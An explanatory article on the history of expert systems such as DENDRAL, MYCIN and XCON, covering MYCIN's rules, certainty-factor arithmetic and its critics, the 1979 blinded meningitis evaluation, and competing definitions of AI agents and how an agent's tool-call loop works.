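# Expert systems and AI agents: written rules, human supervision and independence

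## From programs that advise to programs that act

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions in a narrow field using knowledge supplied by human experts, mostly as if-then rules. In its classic form, it advises a person, who then decides. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions and reacting to the results. Most AI agents in 2026 are built around a language model, a program trained to produce text by predicting what comes next. The step from expert systems to agents involves several changes that can happen separately, though people often describe it as a single change from a supervised tool to a machine that acts independently.

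MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, was an older kind of medical program that only gave advice. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session under a heading of June 1978. The patient was a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. A user at a terminal worked through 43 numbered questions about his cultures, symptoms, history and weight. MYCIN then listed four kinds of bacteria that the treatment should cover and proposed two antibiotics, ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses. The user struck out ampicillin, and MYCIN printed a second proposal with penicillin instead. A physician could follow the advice, change it or ignore it. The man was a real patient, but his doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment.

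Suppose that the owner of a small firm in 2026 gives an AI agent the goal of arranging a two-day workshop for thirty people within a fixed budget. The agent looks up venues, writes to four of them, reads the replies, bargains with one over the price of lunch, corrects the guest list in a shared file and pays a deposit from the firm's account. The owner may see none of this until the invoice arrives. Nobody has typed in the steps, and no person is directing the agent when it exchanges messages with the venues' staff.

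### The basic terms

In this field, a rule is a conditional statement of what to conclude if certain things hold. One of MYCIN's rules is roughly that if the patient has bacterial meningitis, the stained sample showed no organisms and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is among the causes. When MYCIN prints this rule for a user, it also prints the name of the rule's author, Yu. The program's store of rules and facts is its knowledge base. A separate part, the inference engine, selects which rules to apply to the case at hand and draws the conclusions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the research team's book on the project, treats these as the two main parts of an expert system. Because they are separate, an expert can correct a rule about burns without changing the inference engine.

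Machine learning means setting a program's behaviour by fitting it to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Programmers supply examples and a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the program's output matches the examples well enough. Language models are made this way. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, explains that developers fit the model to an enormous body of text, and it then builds sentences and paragraphs one word at a time. The column contrasts the explicitly coded knowledge of older AI with knowledge spread across a network's weights. A reader who wants to know why a language model connected burns with a particular bacterium therefore has no numbered rule to look up and no rule author, such as Yu, to ask.

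The word "agent" describes what a system does and leaves open how it works inside. Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, gives the textbook definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an intelligent agent perceives its environment and takes the actions that maximise its chances of success. Ahuja adds that it can use any method that works, whether symbolic logic or a neural network. This definition is very wide. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, classes even a thermostat as an agent, though only in the lowest of Russell and Norvig's four classes. In 2026, most people who speak of AI agents mean something much narrower, a language model that can take actions.

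### From DENDRAL to agents

The first expert system, DENDRAL, was designed to work out the structure of unknown organic compounds. The Nobel Prize-winning scientist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started the project at Stanford in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL used data from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a small sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. Chemists work backwards from the fragments to the molecule, which is difficult because the number of possible structures rises steeply as molecules get larger.

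DENDRAL identified a molecule's possible structures in three steps. It first used knowledge of chemistry and spectrometry to constrain what the molecule could be. A generator then produced the structures that satisfied those constraints, and a final test removed candidates that failed further criteria. The chemist Carl Djerassi supplied general rules that ruled out implausible structures. The user received a list short enough to check by hand.

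The MYCIN team credits DENDRAL, an earlier program from the same laboratory, with being the first AI program to stress specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. The team may have been biased, but the wider history broadly supports the claim. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that insider accounts agree on a shift in the late 1960s and 1970s from seeking powerful reasoning mechanisms to finding better ways of representing what people know.

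DENDRAL's designers first encoded its knowledge in other forms and later recoded much of it as if-then rules. They also built a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, which proposed new rules from chemical structures and their spectra. Learning from data was therefore part of the first expert-system project, which makes it hard to separate the two eras cleanly.

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s. Newell, an AI pioneer who had brought the kind of rules MYCIN used into the field, called it the "granddaddy of expert systems" in his foreword to the team's book. MYCIN's builders then separated its reasoning program from its medical knowledge, creating a "shell" that other people could load with rules from another field. With shells, expertise began to look like something a company could package and sell.

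In the 1980s many companies invested in expert systems. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the present one, reports that estimates typically put the investment at about $1 billion for 1985 alone. Japan's government backed its Fifth Generation Project, and the United States answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military research programme. Almost every textbook repeated the success story of XCON, a rule-based program that configured orders at the computer maker DEC. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

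The problem with expert systems was maintenance. Communications of the ACM reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the infrastructure and rules of its internal expert systems. Few companies could afford anything similar. Firms that had bought the software because experts were scarce had to hire other experts to maintain it. According to Senator, expert systems were also brittle, meaning that their results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. He adds that they had no common sense and did not learn. Ahuja retells an anecdote in which the AI pioneer John McCarthy described to MYCIN a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, and the program accepted the description.

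Senator's strongest point may be that these programs often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnosed well would not have saved much time.

Funding and interest declined from the late 1980s, in what people in the field call an AI winter. Senator counts an earlier winter in the 1970s, but the historian at Communications of the ACM argues that it never happened. The phrase "expert system" went out of fashion, but the technique survived. During the 1990s the industry renamed it "business logic", and automation by written rules became central to network security, according to the magazine. Oracle and other makers of database software built rule processing into their products. Rule-based systems are still widely used in 2026, mostly as components of larger software and under names that no longer identify them as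 AI.

The other line of descent runs through speech recognition. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to write down what linguists know and instead calculated, from a large body of text, how likely one word was to follow another. It used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. Electronic text was scarce, and the group's best supply was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on language processing.

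Neural networks, which consist of layers of adjustable weights, took longer to win acceptance. The turning point came in 2012, when a network named AlexNet greatly outperformed all its rivals, including programs that specialists had refined for years, in an image-recognition contest. In 2017 researchers at Google proposed the transformer, a network design that could be trained more effectively on many processors at once. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a transformer language model, in November 2022. To measure the effect on research, Senator counted the papers at AAAI, one of the field's main conferences, that named large language models in their titles. The count rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

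When ChatGPT launched, it could only answer. It ran no web searches and had no database of facts to consult, as Communications of the ACM points out, and whatever happened next depended on the person who read the text. From about 2023, developers began to connect language models to outside programs such as browsers, mail accounts and payment services. An agent's use of an outside program is known as a tool call. Developers also ran the models repeatedly, so that the result of one action could inform the choice of the next. People had already imagined in the 1990s that software would search networks for information and bargains on their behalf. Language models added the general ability to read an unfamiliar page or message and produce a usable reply, which those earlier plans had lacked.

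### Four questions inside one contrast

The MYCIN session and the workshop errand differ in several ways, though people usually contrast expert systems with modern AI as if there were only one difference. Four separate questions help tell these differences apart.

One of the four questions is where the system's knowledge comes from. Specialists in infectious disease stated MYCIN's knowledge, and the team wrote it down rule by rule. The agent's knowledge comes mostly from fitting a model to text that people wrote for other purposes. This question is about how the system was built, and it is the only one of the four that you can answer from the labels "expert system" and "machine learning".

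In both scenes, a person set the goal. One wanted advice on an infection, and the other, the owner of the firm, wanted a workshop. The agent had far more freedom than the expert system in choosing how to reach the goal it was given.

MYCIN and the agent differed in who carried out the action. A physician had to write the prescription before MYCIN's advice could help or harm the patient, whereas the agent sent its own messages and paid the deposit itself.

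People tend to assume that the same person can check a system, stop it and answer for what it does. A physician at the terminal could type WHY to see the reasoning behind a question, could disregard the result, and remained responsible for the treatment. The owner of the firm could have read every message before the agent sent it, but did not. If the agent reserves the wrong month, it is unclear whether the owner or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

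People also do not always check a program's output when they can. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and when the other side challenged them, he went back to ChatGPT for copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had only produced text for him to read, so he could have stopped the error. He was the one who got into legal trouble for it.

The answers to these questions can vary independently. ChatGPT in 2022 used learned knowledge but, like MYCIN, left every action to a person. A thermostat follows a fixed rule and switches the heating on without anyone's approval.

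MYCIN's designers first planned a program to monitor physicians' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones, without anyone having to consult it. Such a monitor would have needed much the same medical knowledge as the consultation program they built. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives several reasons for the change of plan. One was a clinical pharmacologist's conviction that a computer aid should suggest therapy as well as diagnosis. Another was that a monitor needed data from three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The team avoided having to link them by having physicians answer the program's questions.

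## How an expert system turns written rules into advice

MYCIN applied its rules to the answers that physicians typed in. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Edward Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains how the program used these rules to arrive at a prescription, and a reader with enough patience could carry out most of the procedure with pencil and paper. Shortliffe built the first version of MYCIN as a doctoral student, and the chapter appears in the 1984 book on the project that he edited with Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist on the team.

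### What a rule contains

RULE037 is a typical example. In slightly reworded form, it runs:

- IF nobody yet knows the organism's identity for certain,
- and the organism is gram-negative,
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it is aerobic,
- THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. Aerobic bacteria grow when oxygen is present, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes many gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how strongly evidence counts against or for a conclusion. The expert who supplied the rule chose this number. MYCIN prints "strongly suggestive" for a factor of 0.8 or more, "suggestive" for one from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" for one below 0.4.

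The program represents the rule as a list in the programming language LISP and produces the English by joining stored phrases. The English is stilted, but each clause matches a clause in the rule that the program runs.

RULE037 refers to "the organism" without naming one because a patient may have several. MYCIN builds a tree for each case, with the patient at the top. Below the patient are the cultures taken, the organisms grown from them and the drugs given against those organisms. MYCIN can then apply RULE037 to ORGANISM-1 and again to ORGANISM-2. It records characteristics of each item in the tree, such as shape or site, and attaches a certainty factor to every value. In 1975 it had 65 such characteristics.

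### Working backwards from the goal

MYCIN reasons by backward chaining: it starts from the question to be settled and looks for rules that could settle it. Every consultation starts from RULE092, and MYCIN asks its dozens of questions in order to apply that rule. Under this rule, if some organism requires treatment and MYCIN has also considered organisms that the laboratory has not grown, it lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. Otherwise, it reports that the patient needs no treatment.

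To apply it, MYCIN has to establish whether any organism requires treatment. Under RULE090, organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so the program must next establish whether a particular organism is significant. It has five rules for this. One of them, RULE038, classifies an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule infers where a culture came from, so MYCIN prints a question and waits for the physician to answer.

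Two procedures, the MONITOR and FINDOUT, do this work by calling each other. The MONITOR goes through the conditions of a rule in order and drops the rule as soon as one fails. When a condition depends on something unknown, the MONITOR calls FINDOUT, which gathers every rule that could supply the missing value and hands each back to the MONITOR. The chain of rules grows until it reaches facts that only the user can provide. The MONITOR ignores any rule that would lead back to a value FINDOUT is already looking for.

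FINDOUT prompts the physician for laboratory results before trying any rules, because a laboratory report is better than an inference. A clinician would also have to infer other facts, such as whether an earlier drug worked, so for these FINDOUT tries the rules first and prompts the physician only if they are not enough. It tries every relevant rule, even after one succeeds, because the rules are uncertain and a later one may strengthen or weaken an earlier conclusion.

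The physician can answer UNKNOWN, and MYCIN then ignores any rule that depends on the answer. They can also rate how certain each possible answer is. If the question is whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, they could enter 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and −8 for pairs, and the program would divide each number by ten to get a certainty factor. Shortliffe points out that such an answer gives MYCIN much more information than UNKNOWN would.

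Because MYCIN tries its rules in an arbitrary order, it could ask an obscure question before an obvious one. Physicians found this annoying, so the team made the program ask a few standard questions as soon as it added a culture or an organism to the tree.

MYCIN chooses the drug in a separate step, using a procedure that Shortliffe admits was "somewhat arbitrary". For each likely organism, it looks up a list of drugs and the probability that a sample of that organism from Stanford Hospital would be sensitive to each one. For *Pseudomonas*, the probability was 0.96 each for colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin, and 0.65 for carbenicillin. The program treats drugs within 0.05 of each other as nearly equal, and if a physician has already started the patient on a drug that may work, it keeps the patient on that drug. It then checks for reasons the patient should not have the drug, and looks for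 a single drug that covers several of the suspected organisms.

### The arithmetic of certainty

Shortliffe works through RULE037 with numbers. MYCIN has the organism as gram-negative with a certainty of 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. The conditions together take the value of the weakest, which is 0.6. MYCIN multiplies this by the rule's own factor:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

MYCIN therefore assigns a certainty of 0.48 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If any of the three conditions had a certainty of 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have treated that condition as false and not applied the rule.

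Now add a second rule, invented for the example, that supports the same conclusion with a result of 0.5. MYCIN combines the two like this:

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

The new rule removes half of the doubt that RULE037 left. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same total, which can never pass 1, however many rules agree. But the total climbs quickly, and ten weak rules at 0.2 each bring it to 0.89.

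Conflicting evidence was harder to handle, and the team changed its formula. At first MYCIN added up belief and disbelief separately, then subtracted disbelief from belief. With eight or nine rules in favour of a hypothesis, belief might reach 0.999. A single opposing rule at 0.8 then left 0.199, just under the cutoff, and MYCIN discarded a hypothesis that almost all the evidence supported. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that this occasionally led to incorrect inferences. From about 1977 the program used a new formula by team member Bill van Melle, which divides the sum of two opposing factors by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. In the example, that gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99.

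### What critics found wrong with the numbers

The team had first tried ordinary probabilities. Bayes' theorem, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, needs far more figures than anyone had for infectious diseases. Other programs needed fewer figures because they relied on the assumption, often false, that one finding has no bearing on another among patients with a given disease. The team hoped certainty factors would avoid both problems.

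J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, criticized the certainty factor model in 1976. Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* shows that a substantial part of the model is equivalent to probability theory with independence assumptions that its designers had not stated. For a single piece of supporting evidence, the certainty factor is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes half of the doubt, so the factor is 0.5. If the same evidence raises a second hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor is 0.75. The first hypothesis is still more probable, but a program that ranks by certainty factor puts it below the second.

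Adams also showed that the hidden assumptions severely limit the strengths that rules can have. If one patient in eleven has a disease and one finding supports that diagnosis with a strength of 0.7, any further finding that is independent in the sense the formula requires can have a strength of at most about 0.04. Otherwise the probability of the disease would rise above 1. An expert who writes one rule for the disease at 0.7 and another at 0.5 has exceeded this limit, and MYCIN would not reveal the error.

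Using the lowest certainty in a group of conditions as the certainty of the whole group causes errors when the conditions exclude one another. If MYCIN assigned a certainty of 0.6 to an organism being a rod and 0.3 to its being a sphere, this method would give "rod and sphere" a certainty of 0.3, even though no organism is both.

*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) raises a deeper objection, which concerns the idea of separate rules and would apply to other formulas too. In its example, neighbours telephone Mr Holmes to report that his burglar alarm is ringing, and a rule with a factor of 0.99 leads from the alarm to a burglary. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. In a certainty-factor system, the earthquake strengthens the belief that the alarm rang, so the rule also strengthens the belief in a burglary. A sensible person would think a burglary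 less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary does not fix the system, because an earthquake would have no bearing on burglary if no neighbour had called. A full repair needs a separate rule for every combination of observations.

Reports with a common origin cause a similar error. After the Chernobyl disaster, someone who heard on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands had died would have become much more confident that it was true, until they learned that all three reports came from one source. The certainty-factor formula gives the same result whether the reports are independent or share a source.

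A logical rule holds regardless of what else is true and how we learned that its conditions hold. Heckerman argues that uncertain rules do not work this way, and that the certainty-factor model treats them as if they did. This difference is awkward for expert systems in general, because much of the appeal of rules was that an expert could add one without studying all the others.

It is surprising that MYCIN gave good advice if its numbers were so faulty. Adams thought the faults did little harm because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper of the MYCIN team tested how much the numbers mattered by rounding the factors in all the rules to coarser scales and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When the only values allowed were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, MYCIN's list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but its therapy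 changed in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three. One drug often covers many organisms, so a wrong list can still lead to the right prescription. This suggests that MYCIN's choice of therapy seldom depended on whether a rule deserved 0.7 or 0.8. The result would not carry over to a field in which each diagnosis had its own treatment.

Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended a different method, the belief network, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. A belief network is a diagram of which things directly influence which others, with probabilities attached. In such a network the alarm has two possible causes, and news of the earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary without any special rule. An expert can also state how likely a symptom is given a disease, which Heckerman reports is the judgment physicians prefer to make.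 MYCIN's rules required them to judge in the other direction, from symptom to disease.

### What the WHY question shows

Whenever MYCIN asks a question, the physician can type RULE to see the rule the program is working on, or WHY to follow the chain of rules further up. If the question is where a culture came from, the first WHY leads to RULE038, which uses the site to determine whether the organism is significant. A second WHY leads to RULE090, which uses that result to determine whether the organism requires treatment, and from there the chain leads to RULE092 and the choice of a drug. HOW traces a conclusion back down to the rules and answers behind it. MYCIN can do this because it records which rule produced each inference and each question.

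A physician who reads such a trace can find the step where the program made a mistake and see, for example, that MYCIN inferred a possible *Pseudomonas* infection from the patient's burns. But the trace gives no reason to believe the rule itself, such as a study or case that the expert had in mind.

The burn rule names only *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect a burned patient. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the experts wanted to make sure that MYCIN took *Pseudomonas* into account because it is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics. The rule's number thus reflects both how probable the infection is and how bad it would be to miss it. A physician who typed WHY could not separate the two, and would naturally read the number as a measure of probability alone.

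The trace also leaves out the reasons for the order of the conditions. Rule writers put the most widely used conditions first so that MYCIN could reject an irrelevant rule early and ask the physician fewer questions. On the screen, such a condition looks the same as a medically important one.

### The blinded test of 1979

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the program, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. The team therefore designed a stricter test of its advice on meningitis. Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe this test in detail in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979.

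A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. He had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral ones. The team wrote a summary of each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on it. They gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. All eight could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription for each case.

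Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them or that a computer was involved. Each specialist first decided how he would treat the patient. A prescription counted as acceptable if he rated it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which a majority of the evaluators (five or more of the eight) accepted the therapy, out of 10 | Cases in which the therapy missed a treatable organism |
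|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, 65 per cent, while the faculty members averaged 55.5. Much of MYCIN's shortfall from 100 per cent comes from disagreement among the evaluators. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, for example, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had chosen the same treatment, but the other four wanted chloramphenicol as well and rejected penicillin alone.

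MYCIN also avoided some errors that people made. Prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times, five of them in the same patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. The clue was that his headache and other neurological symptoms had lasted for a week before he came to hospital. A program that checks every relevant rule does not overlook a detail like that. The physicians who had treated the ten patients did cover every treatable organism, but by using several broad antibiotics at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none.

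Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN had received a higher rating than any of the nine human prescribers. That is true of the 80 individual ratings, but MYCIN only tied with the treatment the patients had actually received on the number of cases with wide approval. The statistical test established that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is plausible from the student's results alone. It did not establish that MYCIN was better than the best faculty member, who was two ratings behind. The safer conclusion is that the program did about as well as Stanford's specialists on cases of this kind.

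The team acknowledged that ten cases were very few, but pointed out that each evaluator had to judge 100 prescriptions, and reported that MYCIN had proved competent in several hundred further cases. Victor Yu, the first author, had also written the meningitis rules. Blinding kept this from influencing the ratings, but the developers were still testing their own program. More important for practice, MYCIN worked from prepared summaries. In a real consultation, a busy person has to notice the right things at the bedside and type them in correctly. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that users of expert systems supply much of the skill themselves.

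### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN never entered routine care. Yu and colleagues found that it prescribed well on paper, but they ended their article by noting that their test left open whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications were.

The way the program worked probably made doctors less likely to use it. A doctor had to answer dozens of questions at a terminal, many about results that another hospital computer already held, to get a second opinion on one decision. Yu and colleagues thought that MYCIN would most help physicians with little experience of a particular infection, and these physicians would have needed it only occasionally. Somebody would also have had to keep the rules up to date. In one of the ten test cases, the latest recommended treatment had appeared only in recent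 issues of specialist journals. MYCIN included it because a research team was still adding to the knowledge base.

XCON, which configured computer orders at DEC, went into daily use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version, called R1. A customer's order was a list of parts, and the program had to check that the list was complete, add anything missing and work out how the parts fitted together. It used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts. The program found a rule whose conditions the facts satisfied, carried it out, added the result to the facts and repeated the process until the configuration was finished. For example, a rule might add a cable if the order included a disk drive but no cable to connect it.

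The direction of reasoning suits the job in each case. Physicians have little time, so it makes sense to start from the goal and ask only for information that could affect it. XCON received the whole order at the start and had to build a working configuration step by step, with no rival hypotheses to test.

XCON had other advantages over MYCIN that had little to do with chaining. Its input already existed as an order, so users didn't have to answer a series of questions. Its results were also easier to check, because people could establish whether the parts of a computer fit together, whereas eight specialists could be evenly divided about the same patient. And DEC both had the problem and benefited from the savings. DEC is the only source for the size of those savings, but it kept paying for the program, which is some evidence that the program was worth having. It also had to keep paying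 people to revise the rules as its products changed.

### Getting rules out of experts

Maintenance was harder because experts could not simply dictate what they knew. The MYCIN team found that experts usually needed help from a knowledge engineer, who worked with them to put their knowledge into a form the program could use. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the term to Edward Feigenbaum, who adapted it from Donald Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering".

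Part of the difficulty is that experts do not think in separate rules. One expert told the team that he would ask about the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already had some reason to suspect it. If the patient had them, he would suspect it even more. Any medical student could follow this advice, but written as a rule, it has the identity of the organism in both its conditions and its conclusion, so MYCIN would have got stuck in a loop trying to apply it. The team had to add a special procedure that holds such rules back until all the others have run.

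MYCIN's format did not allow a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D", so the rule writer split it into three, which could overstate the certainty of D. For example, if the expert would have given the whole statement a factor of 0.5, three separate rules at 0.5 combine to give 0.875 when A, B and C all hold. The team knew about this in the mid-1970s but never changed it, because it had caused no clear problem in practice.

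Choosing the numbers was the hardest part. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints e-mails from February 1976, when Yu was writing the meningitis rules. Yu wanted many small clues, with factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, to add up to a reason for treatment. Clancey objected that MYCIN treats anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, and he could not understand why evidence was worth recording if it left the matter unknown on its own. He suspected that Yu's clues made sense only in certain combinations, and that Yu should have written each combination as a single rule. Yu answered that he believed the clues were independent. Adams was examining this assumption of independence at about the same time.

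Their colleague Jan Aikins worried that, once Yu had finished, a doctor in Boston might not be able to add a meningitis rule without making Yu's rules perform worse. A Stanford professor of infectious diseases had also warned that East Coast specialists would probably disagree with the numbers Stanford chose. Aikins concluded that defining the factors too precisely would invite disagreement, and that the team would do better to spend its experts' time on adding medical knowledge. The rounding test three years later supports this view, at least for the choice of treatment.

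### Outside the field covered

MYCIN could advise only on what its rules covered. The team built it for blood infections and had to write new rules and run another evaluation to extend it to meningitis. Its figures for drug sensitivity came from Stanford's laboratory, so a hospital with different resistance patterns would have had to replace them.

A physician could describe a patient to MYCIN only in terms of the characteristics already in the program, so there was no way to enter an unlisted symptom. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption at present" that these characteristics covered everything relevant. MYCIN could also detect a nonsensical answer only if an expert had written a rule about it. That is presumably why it accepted McCarthy's male patient with amniocentesis, since a team working on infections had little reason to link that test to the patient's sex.

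MYCIN had no general way to recognize that a case was outside its knowledge and refer the patient to someone else, as a human expert often can. If a patient's illness came from something other than an infection, RULE092 could still only recommend drugs or state that the patient did not require therapy. The physician had to understand that this statement applied only to antibiotics.

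## How an AI agent chooses and carries out actions

MYCIN printed its advice, and a physician did the rest. An AI agent also carries out the step it has chosen and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers have argued for decades about which programs count as agents. Some definitions describe what a system does, while others depend on how developers built it.

### What counts as an agent

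In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. He adapted the definition from one he and Nicholas Jennings published in 1995. Autonomy here means that the system acts without intervention from people or other systems and controls its own internal state and behaviour. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, which senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off by itself.

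Wooldridge reserves the term "intelligent agent" for a system that is also flexible, which requires reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. A reactive agent responds in time to changes around it, and a pro-active one takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. Either quality is easy to build alone. An ordinary procedure, for example, can pursue a goal as long as its environment doesn't change while it runs. Combining the two is hard, even for many human managers according to Wooldridge, because an agent has to keep to a plan long enough to finish it but drop the plan once it has become pointless.

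Social ability, in his sense, goes beyond exchanging data, because other parties have their own goals and an agent may have to bargain with them or pay them. He repeats the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money" to contrast agents with objects, the units from which programmers build much ordinary software. One object can make another run a procedure, but an agent may refuse a request.

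Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary software. They noticed that every program is an agent if anything that supplies input counts as an environment. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. A spell checker usually fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as a person types might qualify. Franklin and Graesser count a goal that a designer built in as an agent's own agenda, so a thermostat qualifies. They concede that the class is too large to be useful without further conditions.

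Thirty years later, there is still no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several current definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and their use of outside programs, and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. A 2026 textbook includes network optimisation among an agent's abilities, while a research article from the same year describes agents as communicating with other agents.

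The table applies four of these definitions to four systems. The chatbot can only answer, like ChatGPT at its launch. The coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run tests.

| System | Wooldridge, basic definition | Franklin and Graesser | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Agent | Agent, if read literally | Not an agent |
| MYCIN | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
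| Chatbot | Not an agent | Not an agent | Doubtful | Not an agent |
| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Wooldridge himself excludes MYCIN, which he calls "disembodied" because a user supplied its facts and a third party received its advice. The same reasoning excludes the chatbot. But MYCIN's questions and a chatbot's replies both influence what the user types next, so if the user counts as the environment, both programs affect what they will later sense. Franklin and Graesser avoid this result by adding that no one else should have to supply an agent's input or use its output. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead lists conversation with people among the environments in which an agent can act. Whether a chatbot is an agent thus depends on whether its user counts as part of its environment.

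Anthropic's definition excludes the thermostat because it contains no language model. It would also exclude an expert system that ran a chemical plant unattended, although Wooldridge observes that expert systems for real-time control can look very much like agents. It is better to exclude the thermostat based on its behaviour rather than its components. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, require an agent to create plans suited to their context in an environment where the outcome of an action is uncertain, and a thermostat makes no plans.

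Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree instead of drawing a single line. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines minimum requirements with a spectrum that covers, among other things, how a system interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are and how coherently it behaves over time. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency through seven capacities, such as planning and learning, that a system can have to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust ranks low on this scale, and a program that only sorts images into categories does not usually count as an agent at all.

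The confusion can make agents harder to use. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go in acting on them.

### The loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Ordinary software around the model has to do everything else. Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that crashes on 29 February. The work then goes roughly like this:

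1. The surrounding software assembles a prompt, which contains the user's goal, the developer's instructions and a description of the outside programs available. One of these might open a file, and another might run the tests.
2. The model produces text. This often includes some reasoning, and it contains a proposed step, such as opening the file that handles dates.
3. The software finds the proposed step in the text and makes the tool call.
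4. The software adds the result, here the contents of the file, to the prompt.
5. The software runs the model again on the longer prompt. The model might now propose a change to the file, and after that a test run.

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. Developers can also make the software stop when it reaches a limit on steps or cost, and a person may interrupt it.

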